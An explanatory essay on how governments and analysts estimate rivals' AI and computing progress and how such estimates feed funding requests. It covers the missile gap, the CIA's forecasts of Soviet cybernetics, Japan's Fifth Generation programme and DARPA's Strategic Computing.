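# Estimates of foreign AI progress and their use in arguments for funding

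## How a rival's AI is estimated and how estimates enter budgets

Governments, commissions, companies and research institutes publish capability estimates, which are statements of how advanced another country's artificial intelligence (AI) is. An estimate may be based on the country's spending, its chips and researchers, its models' performance, its military's use of AI, or its leaders' stated intentions. People requesting public money also cite these estimates. American advocates of spending have pointed first to Soviet cybernetics, then to Japanese computers, and then to Chinese AI, and officials in China and Europe point to American AI in much the same way.

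An estimate can support a budget request and still be correct, and some estimates of rivals have been too low.

### Five things that get measured

Spending, apparently the simplest measure, is hard to compare between countries. According to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States, more than 23 times the $12.4 billion in China. That comparison leaves out guidance funds, the Chinese state-backed investment funds that announce a target and seek most of their capital from others. Stanford HAI estimates in *Economy* (2026), the index's chapter on investment, that these funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. That sum can't simply be added to the 2025 figure, because it covers 24 years. Spread evenly, it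 comes to less than $8 billion a year, but AI firms almost certainly drew less in 2000 than in 2023. A like-for-like comparison would need the same definition, period and kind of money for both countries, and even then it would not show what the money bought.

Inputs are the chips, papers, patents, data centres and researchers that go into AI work. Analysts often use patents because they are fairly easy to count, although reported figures can differ. In reports on the same Stanford index, The Next Web (2026) gave Chinese entities 69.7% of the world's AI patents, while CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* gave China 74.2%. Neither share measures the patents' value. CIW added that American patents receive more than half of all forward citations, meaning references from later patents, which suggests that inventors build more on the smaller American stock.

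Model performance comes closest to what most people mean by capability. MeriTalk, an outlet that covers government technology, cited the index in reporting that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, a ranking in which users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Other tests can give a quite different gap, and users' votes don't measure how the two models would do on long and difficult work, what each costs to run, or how many people each country has the chips to serve.

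For military use, analysts usually start from a trial, an exercise or a purchase notice. The hard part is working out from this how many units have the system and can fight with it. Analysts made this kind of mistake with a missile programme before the age of AI. The strongest evidence American analysts had was that the Soviet Union kept testing its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), the SS-6, and they inferred that it would deploy the missile widely. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history by two senior CIA analysts, Parkinson and Potter, recounts that the Soviet Union had in fact decided to limit deployment.

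Statements of intent are easy to collect but also easy to fake. On 5 February 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organized the mass production of ICBMs. That June two CIA officials accepted the boast as fact in an internal paper. National AI strategies and investment targets pose a milder version of this problem, because a government may lack the money or engineers to reach the goals it announces.

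The organizations that produce these estimates differ in what they can see and what they stand to gain. Intelligence agencies have secret sources, so outsiders can seldom check their work. Defence ministries spend the money that their assessments help to justify. Commissions write for the legislature or government that appointed them. Think tanks and university institutes mostly compile public data. Test bodies run the models themselves. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, does this. Companies know their own models best and may want contracts, subsidies or lighter rules.

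Officials with no contract to gain also have reasons to lean towards alarm. In *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Rosenberg (2025) argues that officials face worse consequences for devoting too little to fighting a threat than for devoting too much, and that an agency created to deal with one danger has an incentive to keep that danger looking serious.

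### From a request to money

The US Congress first permits a programme (authorization) and then provides money for it (appropriation). The law requires the president to send a budget request by the first Monday in February for the fiscal year that starts on 1 October. The defence request for fiscal year 2026 arrived late, between May and June 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*. The armed services committees of the House and Senate then question civilian and military leaders at hearings and write the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy and signals what Congress favours but provides no money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The money comes from separate bills, which the appropriations committees draft after their own hearings. Both chambers must pass the same text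 before the president can sign it. If they miss the deadline, a continuing resolution keeps agencies running, usually at about the previous year's rate.

The amounts change between the budget request and the final law. For fiscal year 2026, the administration requested $882.6 billion within the scope of the authorization act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026). The Senate's version would have authorized $914.3 billion, and the enacted law authorized $890.6 billion by the agency's count.

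Claims about a rival can enter the budget process at almost every stage. Departments put them in the justification documents that accompany a request. Generals, officials and company executives make them in testimony. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) reports that the number of witnesses on AI rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025, with industry now the largest group at 37%. Commissions include such claims in reports that recommend specific sums. Lobbyists can take them to any member of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on appropriations explains that even members outside the appropriations committees may submit funding requests and propose wording for committee reports.

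Showing that an estimate of a rival affected funding takes more evidence than the two appearing in the same document. In November 2026, for example, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* presented its recommendation as a response to the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The recommended total for fiscal year 2027 was $1,072.7 billion, about $25 million less than the president had requested in that bill. Within that total, the committee recommended roughly $92 billion above the discretionary request for areas such as munitions and drones. Talk of rivals may have influenced those priorities, but it did not raise the total above the request.

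The administration sought much of that year's AI money through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by simple majority. Of its $1.5 trillion defence request, $350 billion was to come this way, including about $103 billion for next-generation technology and autonomy, a category that includes AI. CSIS noted in *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* that some 70% of the reconciliation request would go to defence-wide accounts, with little public information on what it would fund. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which claim about a rival, if any, was used to justify many of the items. On 24 November 2026 the government was still running on a continuing resolution, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Shortly before the resolution's 11 December deadline, Defense Daily reported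 in *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* that the reconciliation bill appeared to have hit a dead end.

### What counts as threat inflation

Any assessment of a threat carries some ambiguity, and a cautious analyst will lean towards the darker reading. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, a study of how the Bush administration argued for invading Iraq, tried to say where caution ends. He counts any of the following as threat inflation:

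- claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would accept as plausible;
- a steady run of worst-case assertions on matters that have little to do with one another, which neutral analysis would be unlikely to produce;
- a double standard that lets evidence for the worst case pass more easily than evidence against it;
- circular argument, as when officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostility to show that he had forbidden weapons, and cited the weapons to show his hostility.

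In their essay collection *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, Thrall and Cramer (2009) define threat inflation more loosely, as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis of its scope and urgency would justify. They concede that many scholars, including some of their contributors, find this definition imperfect. Both definitions rely on a disinterested expert, and in AI one can be hard to find because many of those who know the most about frontier models work for the companies that build them.

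Scholars also disagree about the motives for threat inflation and how common it is. Realists, as the Thrall and Cramer volume uses the term, hold that most apparent inflation is disagreement over worst cases under real uncertainty. Others attribute it to biases in how people process information, to national identity, or to the electoral and bureaucratic rewards of alarm. Rosenberg reserves the term for knowing exaggeration and uses "threat emphasis" when the speaker sincerely believes the danger to be massive. That distinction matters morally, but applying it requires knowing what the speaker believed. Threat inflation is easier to identify if it is defined as presenting a danger as greater or more certain than the evidence available at the time supports, whether or not the speaker believed it, because this can be checked against documents.

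By this test, an analyst who draws a reasonable conclusion from limited evidence, and says how limited it is, has not inflated the estimate, even if it turns out to be ten times too high.

Armed forces have to prepare for what a rival could do as well as for what it probably will do, so giving the higher figure is not deceptive if it is labeled as a worst case. In June 1961 Roger Hilsman, the head of intelligence at the State Department, argued that an estimate of Soviet missiles should give both the largest force the Soviet Union could have and the force it probably had. The higher figure becomes misleading when someone repeats it without saying that it is only what the rival could have.

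A forecast may also prove wrong because people acted on it. Suppose a commission warns that a rival will overtake the country within five years, the government doubles its research budget in response, and the rival stays behind. The warning may have been sound, but anyone whose alarm came to nothing can claim that the alarm prevented the disaster. Readers can test the warning by checking a part of the forecast that the response could not have changed, such as how many chips the rival already had when the commission wrote.

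### The missile gap, 1957–1961

The dispute over Soviet ICBMs is a useful test because better evidence eventually settled how many missiles the Soviet Union had. It began in August 1957, when the Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test, and grew after two Sputnik launches that autumn. In December American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet missile programme had extremely high priority and might be on a "crash" basis. They had little evidence, because Soviet secrecy was tight and U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country.

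In August 1959 a panel of outside experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft reviewed the test record. The panel had expected 20 to 30 tests since its last meeting but learned of 15, so it concluded that the pace was "deliberate". The agencies adopted that view in the joint estimate they approved in February 1960, which was still far too high, as the figures in Parkinson and Potter show.

| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | Air Force forecast | Joint forecast |
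|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The joint forecast of Soviet missiles for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times the real number. The analysts had assumed that if the Soviet Union was continuously testing a missile, it would deploy that missile in quantity. But the SS-6 was a poor weapon because its fuel could not stay in the missile for long and it needed a huge support base.

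Many people found the high estimates useful. Air Force generals said publicly that the Soviet Union could destroy America's retaliatory forces, and Senators Stuart Symington, Henry Jackson, Lyndon Johnson and John Kennedy supported them. The columnist Joseph Alsop promoted the missile gap in print. When Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, presented a more moderate estimate to a joint Senate hearing in January 1960, Johnson asked why the basis for the estimate had changed. A year earlier, a defense secretary had testified that the Soviets "could have" a three-to-one lead in missiles. His successor now said that the agencies were looking at what the Soviets intended to do. The senators had been given a worst case one year and a best guess the next, and some suspected they were being misled.

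Over the following months a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range. The Air Force argued that collectors were missing the evidence. That was possible, given how much territory nobody had photographed, but no failed search could refute the argument. In August 1960 the Corona satellite programme returned its first film. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a retrospective by Bird and Bird, two retired CIA analysts, reports that this single mission yielded more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who was spying for the CIA and the British, told his handlers that the gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev was bluffing. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of current strength to between 10 and 25 launchers, still above the true figure. Four days later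 Alsop reported the lower numbers in the *Washington Post*.

The CIA's overestimates are better described as honest error than as threat inflation. Bird and Bird call the accepted estimates "reasonable, although erroneous", and CIA analysts did lower their figures as the tests fell short and the searches failed. That defence is weaker for the Air Force, which raised its forecast to 700 missiles by mid-1963 while most of the other agencies were cutting theirs. It also did not at first share its list of suspected sites with the committee responsible for checking them. Bird and Bird observe that the worst exaggerations came from the service most likely to benefit. CIA veterans wrote both histories, and the CIA came out of the affair with a larger role in military analysis. Their harsh criticism of the Air Force should therefore be read with some caution, although the launcher counts alone are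 damaging to the Air Force.

However, an estimate can serve the interests of the agency that made it and still be accurate. Parkinson and Potter note that the dissenting footnotes to the August 1960 estimate supported each service's short-term interests. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave the lowest figures and came closest to the truth.

Spending had already begun to rise. Bird and Bird write that the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once, and to begin new spending on science and student aid. Rosenberg describes how the Eisenhower administration and its allies in Congress used Sputnik to pass the National Defense Education Act, whose supporters had domestic aims of their own. It is hard to say how much of this the exaggerated forecasts caused, because Sputnik and the ICBM test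 were real achievements that would have alarmed Congress anyway. The forecasts were about launchers on Soviet soil, and American spending does not explain why only four of them existed in mid-1961. The forecasts therefore can't be defended as a warning that worked, even though American missile programmes helped to put the United States ahead.

### Five questions for each case

The missile gap can be judged this closely because the claims, the stakes and the eventual missile count are all on record. AI cases are usually less clear, but the same questions apply.

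1. What exactly did someone claim? A forecast, an upper limit and a description of the present need different evidence, and a claim about spending is not yet a claim about capability.
2. What evidence did they have at the time? Later discoveries can show that an estimate was wrong, but not that it was unreasonable when its author made it.
3. Who made the claim, and what did they stand to gain? A stake is a reason to check the figure, and no substitute for checking it.
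4. What did they ask for? The answer may be a sum, a programme, a contract or a change in the law, and Congress may have authorized it without ever appropriating the money.
5. What did later evidence show, about the rival's real position and about whether the request succeeded?

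## Soviet cybernetics, 1961–1967

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed cybernetics in 1948 as a science of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the results of its actions and adjusts what it does next, as a thermostat does. In the Soviet Union the word came to cover much more, including information theory, computer simulation, mathematical economics, models of the brain and the work that Americans had begun to call artificial intelligence.

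Soviet scientists had political reasons to use the term "cybernetics" broadly. The Soviet press attacked cybernetics as a pseudo-science in the early 1950s, but it became respectable after Stalin's death, and researchers whose fields had suffered under him adopted the name for protection. Geneticists, for example, called their subject "biological cybernetics". The historian Slava Gerovitch describes this movement and the American reaction to it in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009). His essay draws on White House papers and was not peer-reviewed.

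In October 1961, in time for the Communist Party's Twenty-Second Congress, the Cybernetics Council of the Soviet Academy of Sciences published the volume *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*. Soviet cyberneticians wanted regional computer centres to collect economic data, and a national network to join them into a single system for controlling the economy. In the programme it adopted at the congress, the Party promised wide use of cybernetics and computers in industry, planning and administration. In 1962 Aksel Berg, the engineer admiral who chaired the council, promised that "cybernetic machines" would solve the problem of continuous optimal planning.

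The promises made for Soviet cybernetics make more sense as bids for support than as forecasts. Computerized planning threatened the officials who already did the planning, and they resisted it at every level. Gerovitch describes how government agencies slowed the reform through reviews, revisions and reorganizations until it stopped.

### From the CIA to the president

The CIA set up a special branch to study Soviet cybernetics. In August 1961, before the congress met, the agency's senior research staff reported that the Soviet Union was ready to use cybernetic control for "the shaping of society as a whole".

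On 15 October 1962 John J. Ford, who headed the CIA's task force on Soviet cybernetics, spoke to Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at the home of Robert McNamara, the defense secretary. News of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted him. Two days later Ford sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger Jr., a special assistant to the president. He wrote that the Communist countries had a bloc-wide programme to win the East–West conflict with the help of cybernetics, and that the United States had neither a programme nor a philosophy for developing it. His claim was about intent and organization, and the passages Gerovitch quotes give no count of Soviet computers or automated factories. Ford wrote as a private citizen and the CIA took no official position, so his warning was not a formal intelligence estimate.

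Ford had described a Soviet research programme, and Schlesinger went further by warning of its possible effect on industry. On 20 October, during the missile crisis, he wrote to Robert Kennedy that the "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give the Soviet Union a tremendous advantage. He warned that by 1970 it might have whole groups of industries controlled by self-teaching computers, and that if Americans went on neglecting the field, "we are finished".

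On 28 November President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to set up a panel to compare American and Soviet work. Wiesner was not hostile to the subject, since he regarded Wiener as his mentor. Walter Rosenblith, a biophysicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), chaired the panel, and its members included the economist Kenneth Arrow, the mathematician John Tukey and the psychologist George Miller. It met several times in 1963 and stopped work after Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation.

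Arrow wrote that Soviet mathematical planning amounted to no more than the operations research that American corporations were already doing, and that nobody had worked out how to make good use of the data the Soviets were collecting. Gerovitch presents this as part of the panel's evaluation, but he dates the letter in a footnote to 1 November 1962, four weeks before the president asked for a panel. Arrow had sent it to Walter Heller, the president's chief economic adviser, and it survives in Schlesinger's papers. The White House therefore probably had a strong expert dissent before it ordered the study.

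In February 1963 Wiesner received a manuscript from George Paloczi-Horvath, a Hungarian émigré who warned that without a new crash programme the public would soon worry about a "computer-gap" instead of the missile gap. Wiesner thought the idea of a cybernetics gap "ridiculous in the extreme", according to a 2003 book of memoirs about him. He nevertheless sponsored Paloczi-Horvath's further research and the publication of his book.

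### What the CIA forecast and what existed

The CIA kept reporting on Soviet cybernetics after the panel had stopped. In February 1964 it sent a secret report to about a hundred people in the Defense Department, the State Department, the National Security Agency, NASA and other agencies. A longer study followed in January 1965. The CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (October 1966) described a planned "Unified Information Network" as the future nervous system of the Soviet government.

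| Date | Forecast or claim | What Gerovitch found |
|---|---|---|
| October 1962 | Schlesinger: by 1970, self-teaching computers may control whole groups of industries | On a visit in 1964, the only modern automated plant Wiesner could find bottled champagne |
| February 1964 | CIA: architects and engineers are drawing up plans for the Moscow centre of an automated economic information system, on a site already chosen | The institute responsible for the concept had a few crowded rooms and no computer |
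| January 1965 | CIA: "satellite" computer centres will be connected region by region by 1967 | The institute got its first computer in 1967 and put it in a local high school; its first network had two machines |
| October 1966 | CIA: 350 computer centres "might become nodes" in the national network | Such centres rarely had more than one machine, and no network linked them |

The Soviet government created the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in 1963 to develop a computerized system for managing the national economy. Its first computer, a Ural-14B, was slow and unreliable and had little memory, so the staff connected it to a more powerful machine at their Leningrad branch to run a few experimental simulations. They asked the Ministry of Defense to open the network it was building to civilian use. The ministry replied that it was getting all the money it asked for while the institute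 was getting nothing, and that if they cooperated, neither would get any. The institute soon dropped the national system and turned to mathematical models. Computers were scarce elsewhere too, and Lithuania had only nine in 1968.

Some of the CIA's errors were larger than others. The 1964 statement about architects may have been literally true, because the institute's new building took more than ten years to construct and opened only in the mid-1970s, but the CIA was wrong to treat drawings as a sign that the system was coming. When the date given in the 1965 forecast passed, the institute meant to design a regional network had nothing like one in place.

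Gerovitch writes that CIA analysts "wildly overestimated" the threat. That is a fair description of the 1965 forecast but somewhat harsh on the 1966 report, which gave no completion date for the network and described the Soviets as "still at an early stage". The count of centres rose from 240 in December 1964 to 350 a year later, but according to a footnote, the additional 110 were "built or identified" during 1965, so some of the increase may have come from American analysts finding centres that already existed.

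The same CIA report contains evidence against Schlesinger's forecast for 1970. Americans who attended a Soviet conference on automatic control in September 1965 had the impression that most computer control there was still being planned. The computers already in use mainly processed and displayed data for human operators and did not run the process themselves.

### Mistaking a proposal for a policy

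Gerovitch argues that CIA analysts apparently confused the enthusiasm of Soviet cyberneticians with government policy. In the preface to the 1966 report, for example, the CIA stated that the Party had "decided" in 1961 to make cybernetics an instrument of national policy. The Party programme had promised wide use of computers, but this was not a decision to fund a national network and force ministries to join it.

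Once analysts believed that a central programme existed, they could count almost any activity in the field as progress towards its goal. For 1965 they listed at least four new journals, at least six major conferences and six new cybernetics institutes, which they said roughly doubled the number of institutes. Yet their own descriptions show that two of the six, at Yerevan and Baku, were reorganized from existing computer centres, which by itself added no computing power.

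The CIA's sources made the problem worse because the journals, conference papers and popular articles came mostly from people who wanted cybernetics to succeed. Officials who opposed the reform could work against it through administrative reviews, which foreign readers would seldom see, so the CIA was in effect reading one side of a Soviet budget dispute.

The analysts had some evidence of official backing. They cited a March 1966 report in the newspaper *Izvestia* that the government had adopted a decree on a state network of computation centres. A senior economic official had also announced in March 1965 that 119 plants and combines would get computers within two years. The analysts could reasonably conclude that the leadership favoured computers. To forecast a working network, they also needed to know who would pay for it, who would build the machines and whether their owners would share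 them.

CIA analysts knew a good deal about Soviet computers. The Soviets had just revealed the BESM-6, which could perform up to a million operations a second. The analysts considered it a marked advance but expected widely available machines based on the design to take some years, and they blamed the country's computing weaknesses on poor production technology. They still gave the network prominence that this finding did little to support.

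### The 1964 report on Soviet AI

*Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR*, which the CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence issued in September 1964, was narrower and more careful. It relied chiefly on Soviet open literature and left out conventional digital computing and the direct control of industrial processes. It described AI as a "far out" field whose potential nobody could yet evaluate. Its main conclusion was that Soviet research was about as advanced as American research and would probably progress at least as fast.

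The CIA's best-supported judgment was on pattern recognition, which meant getting machines to identify letters, shapes and other images. The agency rated Soviet progress as comparable with American progress and credited Soviet scientists with original theory. Mark Ayzerman, at an institute in Moscow, had taught a computer to tell handwritten digits apart. He gave it ten examples each of five digits, and his better method then classified 150 new examples of each without a mistake. With all ten digits, accuracy fell to 85%. The CIA noted that this method closely resembled one used in a nearly operational American device for identifying sonar contacts.

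The judgment seems to have held up. In 1966 the CIA described Ayzerman's approach as probably the major Soviet mathematical contribution to teaching machines to sort inputs into classes. This is weak confirmation, since the same office wrote both reports. The hardware was modest. According to the 1966 report, one department of the Academy of Sciences listed among its achievements a computer that could distinguish squares, circles and triangles.

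The analysts were more divided on machine learning. They thought the leading Soviet researchers compared favourably with their Western counterparts, but put the Soviet Union two to three years behind the United States in self-organizing systems as of 1961. They got that figure by comparing papers from a 1961 symposium in Kiev with papers from a 1959 American conference, and finding similar topics and a similar level of achievement. Anyone with both sets of papers could repeat the comparison, but it covered only published work. The CIA believed that the Soviets had not published a significant part of their research in this area, so the true lag could have been shorter.

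In 1964 the CIA also rated Soviet work on search, in which a machine looks through possible solutions to a problem, as equal to American work. This rating was less secure, because it is hard to reconcile with what the agency said two years later. In 1966 it described the Soviets as latecomers to heuristic programming, which uses rules of thumb to shorten a search, and said that their approaches were generally similar to American work and based on it.

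The analysts reported that Soviet work on machine planning (working out a solution in advance) and induction (generalizing from experience) was at a very early stage, and that the West had made little progress. Nothing in the 1966 report contradicts them. The analysts also reported growing laboratory work on brain modelling and strong official emphasis on it, but did not claim a Soviet lead. Their caution was justified, because by 1966 the most ambitious attempt to model the human mind had produced what the CIA called "a rather gross block diagram".

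The overall judgment of parity had less support than most of the findings behind it. The CIA acknowledged that the field had no standard criteria for assessing Soviet research. An American expert who found no Soviet work on his own approach would rate the country lower, while experts who opposed that approach would say the Soviets had avoided a dead end. "About as advanced" was therefore an informed impression. The forecast of equal or faster progress had even less support, because the analysts attributed the apparent Soviet speed to official backing without measuring it. They also expected Soviet engineers to be able to build the equipment that new theories required. The engineers did build an advanced machine, the BESM-6, but because of the production problems that the CIA reported in 1966, few researchers were likely to get one soon.

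Given the evidence available at the time, Schlesinger's letter was threat inflation. So was Ford's summary, at least in its certainty that cybernetics was the enemy's principal strategy. The 1964 AI report mostly was not, because it gave its sources, admitted that it had no standard of measurement, and rated the Soviets as behind in areas where the papers seemed to show it.

### Whether American money followed

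The people raising the alarm seldom named a sum. Paloczi-Horvath wanted a crash programme, and Ford complained that the United States had no programme, implying that it should start one. The 1964 AI report's conclusions contain no request. The closest the 1966 report comes to one is a footnote in which the CIA observed that the United States still had no institute modelled on the RAND Corporation for studying how societies change, despite many proposals to foundations.

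The 1966 report's readership also limited its use in arguments for funding. Of the 210 copies on its distribution list, about half were for the CIA itself, 76 were for the Defense Intelligence Agency, and one was for the president's science adviser. The list includes no congressional committee or budget office. Officials who read the report could still have used it in their own funding requests, but nothing in the list suggests that the CIA wrote it to win an appropriation.

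Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who took part in the panel's work, wrote in his 1991 memoir that American AI research would have had all the funding it could use for years if he and his colleagues had called Soviet cybernetics dangerous. Instead, they reported that the CIA's document was "a fairy story". Simon wrote this almost thirty years later, and it flatters him, but Arrow's 1962 letter supports his account of what the experts thought.

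American AI research did receive a lot of money at about that time. From 1963, the Information Processing Techniques Office, part of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), paid for Project MAC at MIT and other AI work. Marvin Minsky, one of the MIT researchers, recalled having more money than they could spend. The same office later built the ARPANET, the computer network from which the internet grew. Gerovitch connects these events to the cybernetics scare, which he says drew American science administrators' attention to human-machine interaction.

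His evidence for the connection consists mostly of personal ties. J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who ran the ARPA office, had attended Wiener's weekly circle and audited his lectures. He had worked closely with Rosenblith and Miller, who both joined Wiesner's panel. Wiesner was a friend from MIT, and Licklider divided his time between ARPA and Wiesner's White House office. Licklider had very likely heard about Soviet cybernetics through these contacts.

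Licklider's ideas were older than the scare over Soviet cybernetics. His interest in cybernetics dated from the years after the Second World War, and he described a network of shared computers in a 1960 article, two years before Ford spoke at McNamara's house. He promoted interactive computing to the Pentagon as a solution to its command and control problems. In 1963 he urged the research groups he was funding to make their incompatible systems work together, and under Robert Taylor, who ran the office from 1965 to 1969, the ARPANET began as a way for such groups to share computing resources. These reasons are enough to explain the projects without referring to a Soviet network.

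Gerovitch cites no budget request, testimony or ARPA memorandum that gave Soviet cybernetics as a reason for the spending. Shared acquaintances and a coincidence in timing make some influence possible, but they are weak evidence that the scare affected funding. A single document from Licklider's office justifying a project on the basis of the Soviet programme would change that assessment.

The scare may even have reduced funding for one group of American researchers. Gerovitch argues that federal money became harder to win for work called cybernetics because the name now sounded communist. He quotes Heinz von Foerster, a leading cybernetician, who recalled that officials wanted to chase the field out as fast as they could. But von Foerster was not a neutral witness, and Wiener's pacifism had already brought the subject under suspicion, so it is hard to say how much of the neglect came from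 fear of the Soviet programme.

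## Japan's Fifth Generation computers, 1981–1992

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced a ten-year programme to develop a "fifth generation" of computers capable of human intelligence. By the usual count, the first four generations had run on vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits, and chips that could hold a whole processor. MITI had the authority and money to start the programme, and work began in 1982 at a new central laboratory, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), with staff from the Japanese computer manufacturers.

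### Computers that draw conclusions

A conventional program specifies which steps the computer carries out and in what order. In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. Given that Aiko is Ken's mother, that Ken is Yumi's father, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can conclude that Aiko is Yumi's grandparent. Each use of a rule is one logical inference.

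*Aim of the Project*, ICOT's own summary, describes inference over stored knowledge as the core of future computing. An expert's knowledge might take thousands of rules to express, and the possible chains of inference multiply quickly, so ICOT planned to divide the work among hundreds of parallel processors. Akarinohon's encyclopedia article *Fifth Generation Computer* gives the target as 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second, when a typical workstation performed about 100,000. The schedule allowed three years for initial research, four for building the parts, and three for a working prototype. The planners hoped that such machines would eventually translate between languages, raise productivity in small firms, and support medicine and education in an ageing society.

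Histories of AI often put the planned cost at about $850 million, which assumed large contributions from industry. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts actual spending at ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million at ¥130 to the dollar. At the 1982 rate of roughly ¥250, the same sum would be about $217 million. Akarinohon gives a slightly higher total of just under ¥57 billion, probably because it counts spending up to 1994, after the main project had ended. It also puts the project's yearly spending at less than 1% of all research and development spending in the electronics and communications equipment industry.

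### The Feigenbaum and McCorduck book

Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and science writer Pamela McCorduck brought the project to a wide American public in 1983 with *The Fifth Generation*, subtitled *Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World*. A text under their names in *The fifth generation* (Creative Computing, 1984) opens with the Chinese strategist Sun Tzu's teaching that knowledge is power. They add that officers of the Japanese Imperial Navy memorized his treatise in the Second World War.

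In *fifth generation*, a review for the magazine *Reason*, the AI pioneer John McCarthy (1984) summarized the book as arguing that Japan would have substantial success and that the United States would fall behind unless it made a similar effort. The Christian Science Monitor, in *The great race*, reported that 40 Japanese researchers would introduce machines capable of intelligent reasoning in ten years, "if all goes according to schedule". Compute! (1983), a magazine for computer owners, called the book "more a call to arms" than an attempt to scare people into trade barriers.

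Feigenbaum and McCorduck listed several options for the United States, including joining forces with Japan and settling for a future as the world's "truck garden". They preferred a national centre for knowledge technology, which would gather all knowledge and distribute it far more cheaply and quickly than existing methods could.

Feigenbaum stood to benefit from a national centre because it would have supported work on expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to problems such as medical diagnosis. He was a leading developer of these systems and had co-founded two companies in the field, IntelliGenetics (later IntelliCorp) and Teknowledge. Both later worked on expert-system software for Strategic Computing, the largest American programme to follow the Japanese announcement. The book can't have inspired that programme, because a Pentagon official had already proposed it in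 1982.

### What DARPA already wanted

The official was Robert Kahn, who ran the Information Processing Techniques Office at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, formerly ARPA). The office had paid for Project MAC in the 1960s. Kahn took charge in 1979, two years before MITI's announcement, on the condition that the office get a larger budget. By 1982 its budget had recovered to $82 million.

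*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding, describes why Kahn wanted still more money. He thought that computers would transform the economy and national defence, and that microchips, parallel computers and AI were all close to major advances. He worried that universities were too short of money to pursue them. Japan became one of his reasons only in 1981. Roland and Shiman write that the United States was then clearly ahead of every other country in virtually every important aspect of computer research and development.

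Kahn took his idea to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, that autumn. Cooper believed that the Japanese mainly wanted machine translation, and he came to think that they posed no major threat to the United States, partly because of the technical path they had chosen. But Roland and Shiman write that the Japanese project gave him "a potent political lever for attracting new money to U.S. computer research". They interviewed DARPA veterans in the 1990s, when the project was ending or over, so Cooper may have remembered himself as less worried than he was.

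In September 1982 Kahn asked in writing for between $648 million and $730 million over six years, on top of existing budgets, and justified the request by competition with Japan. He warned that AI was "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field" and wrote that the Japanese planned to spend five times as much as the United States on "generic AI based technology". The five-to-one figure is hard to check because it depends on what Kahn counted as generic AI. Kahn cited a rival's programme as the reason for a specific sum, and a document in which an official does this is missing for Soviet cybernetics.

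Cooper then sounded out influential members of Congress and their aides, who liked the idea but advised him to bring a clear, hard-hitting proposal. Kahn's next draft, finished in May 1983, offered the armed forces a pilot's assistant, a battle management system and a self-steering underwater vehicle. It also replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the rival. The research still centred on microchips, parallel computers and AI, and the price had not changed much. The first phase would cost $689 million, only $130.5 million of it for military applications.

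DARPA published its plan, *Strategic Computing*, in October 1983. It estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million, starting with $50 million in fiscal year 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986. Neither the summary nor the chapters that set out the military and economic cases mention Japan. The military case concerns the need to defend against "massed forces" and the failure of computers to adapt to surprises. It gives the example of a radar that lost track of four aircraft in a then-recent conflict when they suddenly flew off in different directions, and that took several days to reprogram. The economic case comes closer to the subject of Japan, arguing that if the United States competes aggressively, "it will gain access to enormous new commercial markets". The subtitle, *New-Generation Computing Technology*, is also almost identical to ICOT's name.

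DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research under the programme between 1983 and 1993. Roland and Shiman write that Cooper sold it by connecting Kahn's ideas to President Reagan's military buildup and to congressional concern about Japan. Nobody can say how much Congress would have provided for the buildup alone. Kahn had been asking for more money since 1979 and would probably have done so again in any case. The Japanese announcement most likely affected the timing and scale of his request by giving him a reason to ask for a large new programme instead of another yearly increase.

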